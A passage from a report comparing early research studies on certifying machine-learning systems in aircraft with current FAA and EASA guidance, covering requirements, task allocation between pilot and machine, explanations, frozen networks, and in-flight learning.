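| Make requirements verifiable | Rockwell Collins and SIFT, 2015 | Measurable performance, including the FAA's six characteristics | Adopted |
| Document the design and make it transparent | Rockwell Collins and SIFT, 2015 | Records of data and training; explanations for engineers and pilots | Adopted in another form |
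| Argue safety through an assurance case | Honeywell, 2013; Honeywell and SRI, 2018 | FAA-sponsored research on the Overarching Properties | Research only |
| Derive requirements from the crew's work | Honeywell and SRI, 2018 | EASA's description of users, tasks and scenarios | Adopted |
| Decide in advance who has authority | Honeywell and SRI, 2018 | One holder for each task, with human override at Level 2 | Adopted |
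| Improve STPA and use it to find hazards | Honeywell and SRI, 2018 | Existing safety assessments with extra guidance for AI | Left aside |
| Monitor the whole aircraft against a model of safe flight | Honeywell and SRI, 2018 | Monitoring of an AI system's data and performance | Adopted in another form |
| Design a copilot that never gives up | Honeywell and SRI, 2018 | EASA's draft guidance for Level 3 | Not settled |

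EASA's approach most closely matches the NASA-sponsored studies in how it expects designers to describe the job. EASA wants applicants to list everyone who will use the system, what each person is trying to do, and which tasks belong to the person or the machine. The scenarios have to include times when the system performs badly. Alves and colleagues started in much the same way, by writing out what two pilots do on a flight between Seattle and Phoenix.

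EASA also says that a person and a machine must never have the same task at once. In its example of a descent, the machine manages speed while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. This prevents conflicting commands to the same control, but the two tasks still affect each other. If the pilot lowers the nose too far, the aircraft may go too fast even with the throttles closed. Someone would still have to analyse that kind of interaction, which STPA is designed to do.

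The current European position on explanations is close to that of the 2018 study. EASA distinguishes technical explanations for engineers and investigators from timely, understandable ones for pilots. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Both authorities have avoided Honeywell's hardest problem, covering the learned state space. With a frozen network, engineers only have to cover the inputs. This is still difficult for a camera but manageable for an altitude adviser that takes four numbers.

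Freezing the network also eases Honeywell's worry about tool qualification. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training software and to check the trained network independently, and that check is much less useful if the network changes afterward. Applicants have to qualify the training tools only if they want credit for the training process itself.

These similarities don't show that the studies influenced the rules, because anyone who tried to apply DO-178C to a neural network would soon run into the same trouble with requirements, traceability and coverage. None of the three studies is among the 14 works that Bezzecchi and colleagues cite. But Cofer may well have carried some ideas from one project to the next, since he co-wrote both the 2015 survey and the comparison of FAA and EASA rules, and worked on Collins's monitored taxiing network in between.

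### Learning in flight

Initial approvals still exclude systems that keep learning in flight, which the first two studies set out to examine. The FAA's roadmap limits those approvals to systems that don't learn in operation, EASA's 2024 guidance requires a frozen model, and the draft joint standard covers only machine learning that doesn't adapt.

The additions now in progress don't clearly change this. EASA's announcement of its June 2026 draft mentions reinforcement learning but not learning in operation. The two are different because an agent can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then stay frozen throughout its service. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a page listing the joint committee's work, gives mid-2027 as the target for a report on what ED-324 would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

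Another reason Honeywell's adaptive controller fits the new rules badly is that engineers write its equations and learning rule by hand, and it may have no training data. The W-shaped process would offer little help because it concentrates on data and a finished model. DO-178C would still apply to the code, with all the difficulties that Honeywell found in 2013.

A manufacturer could still propose such a controller to the FAA through an issue paper. The RCL agreement would be a weak precedent, because Collins's test results apply to a network that does not change after testing. The manufacturer would need evidence about every set of gains the controller might reach, probably at Level A.
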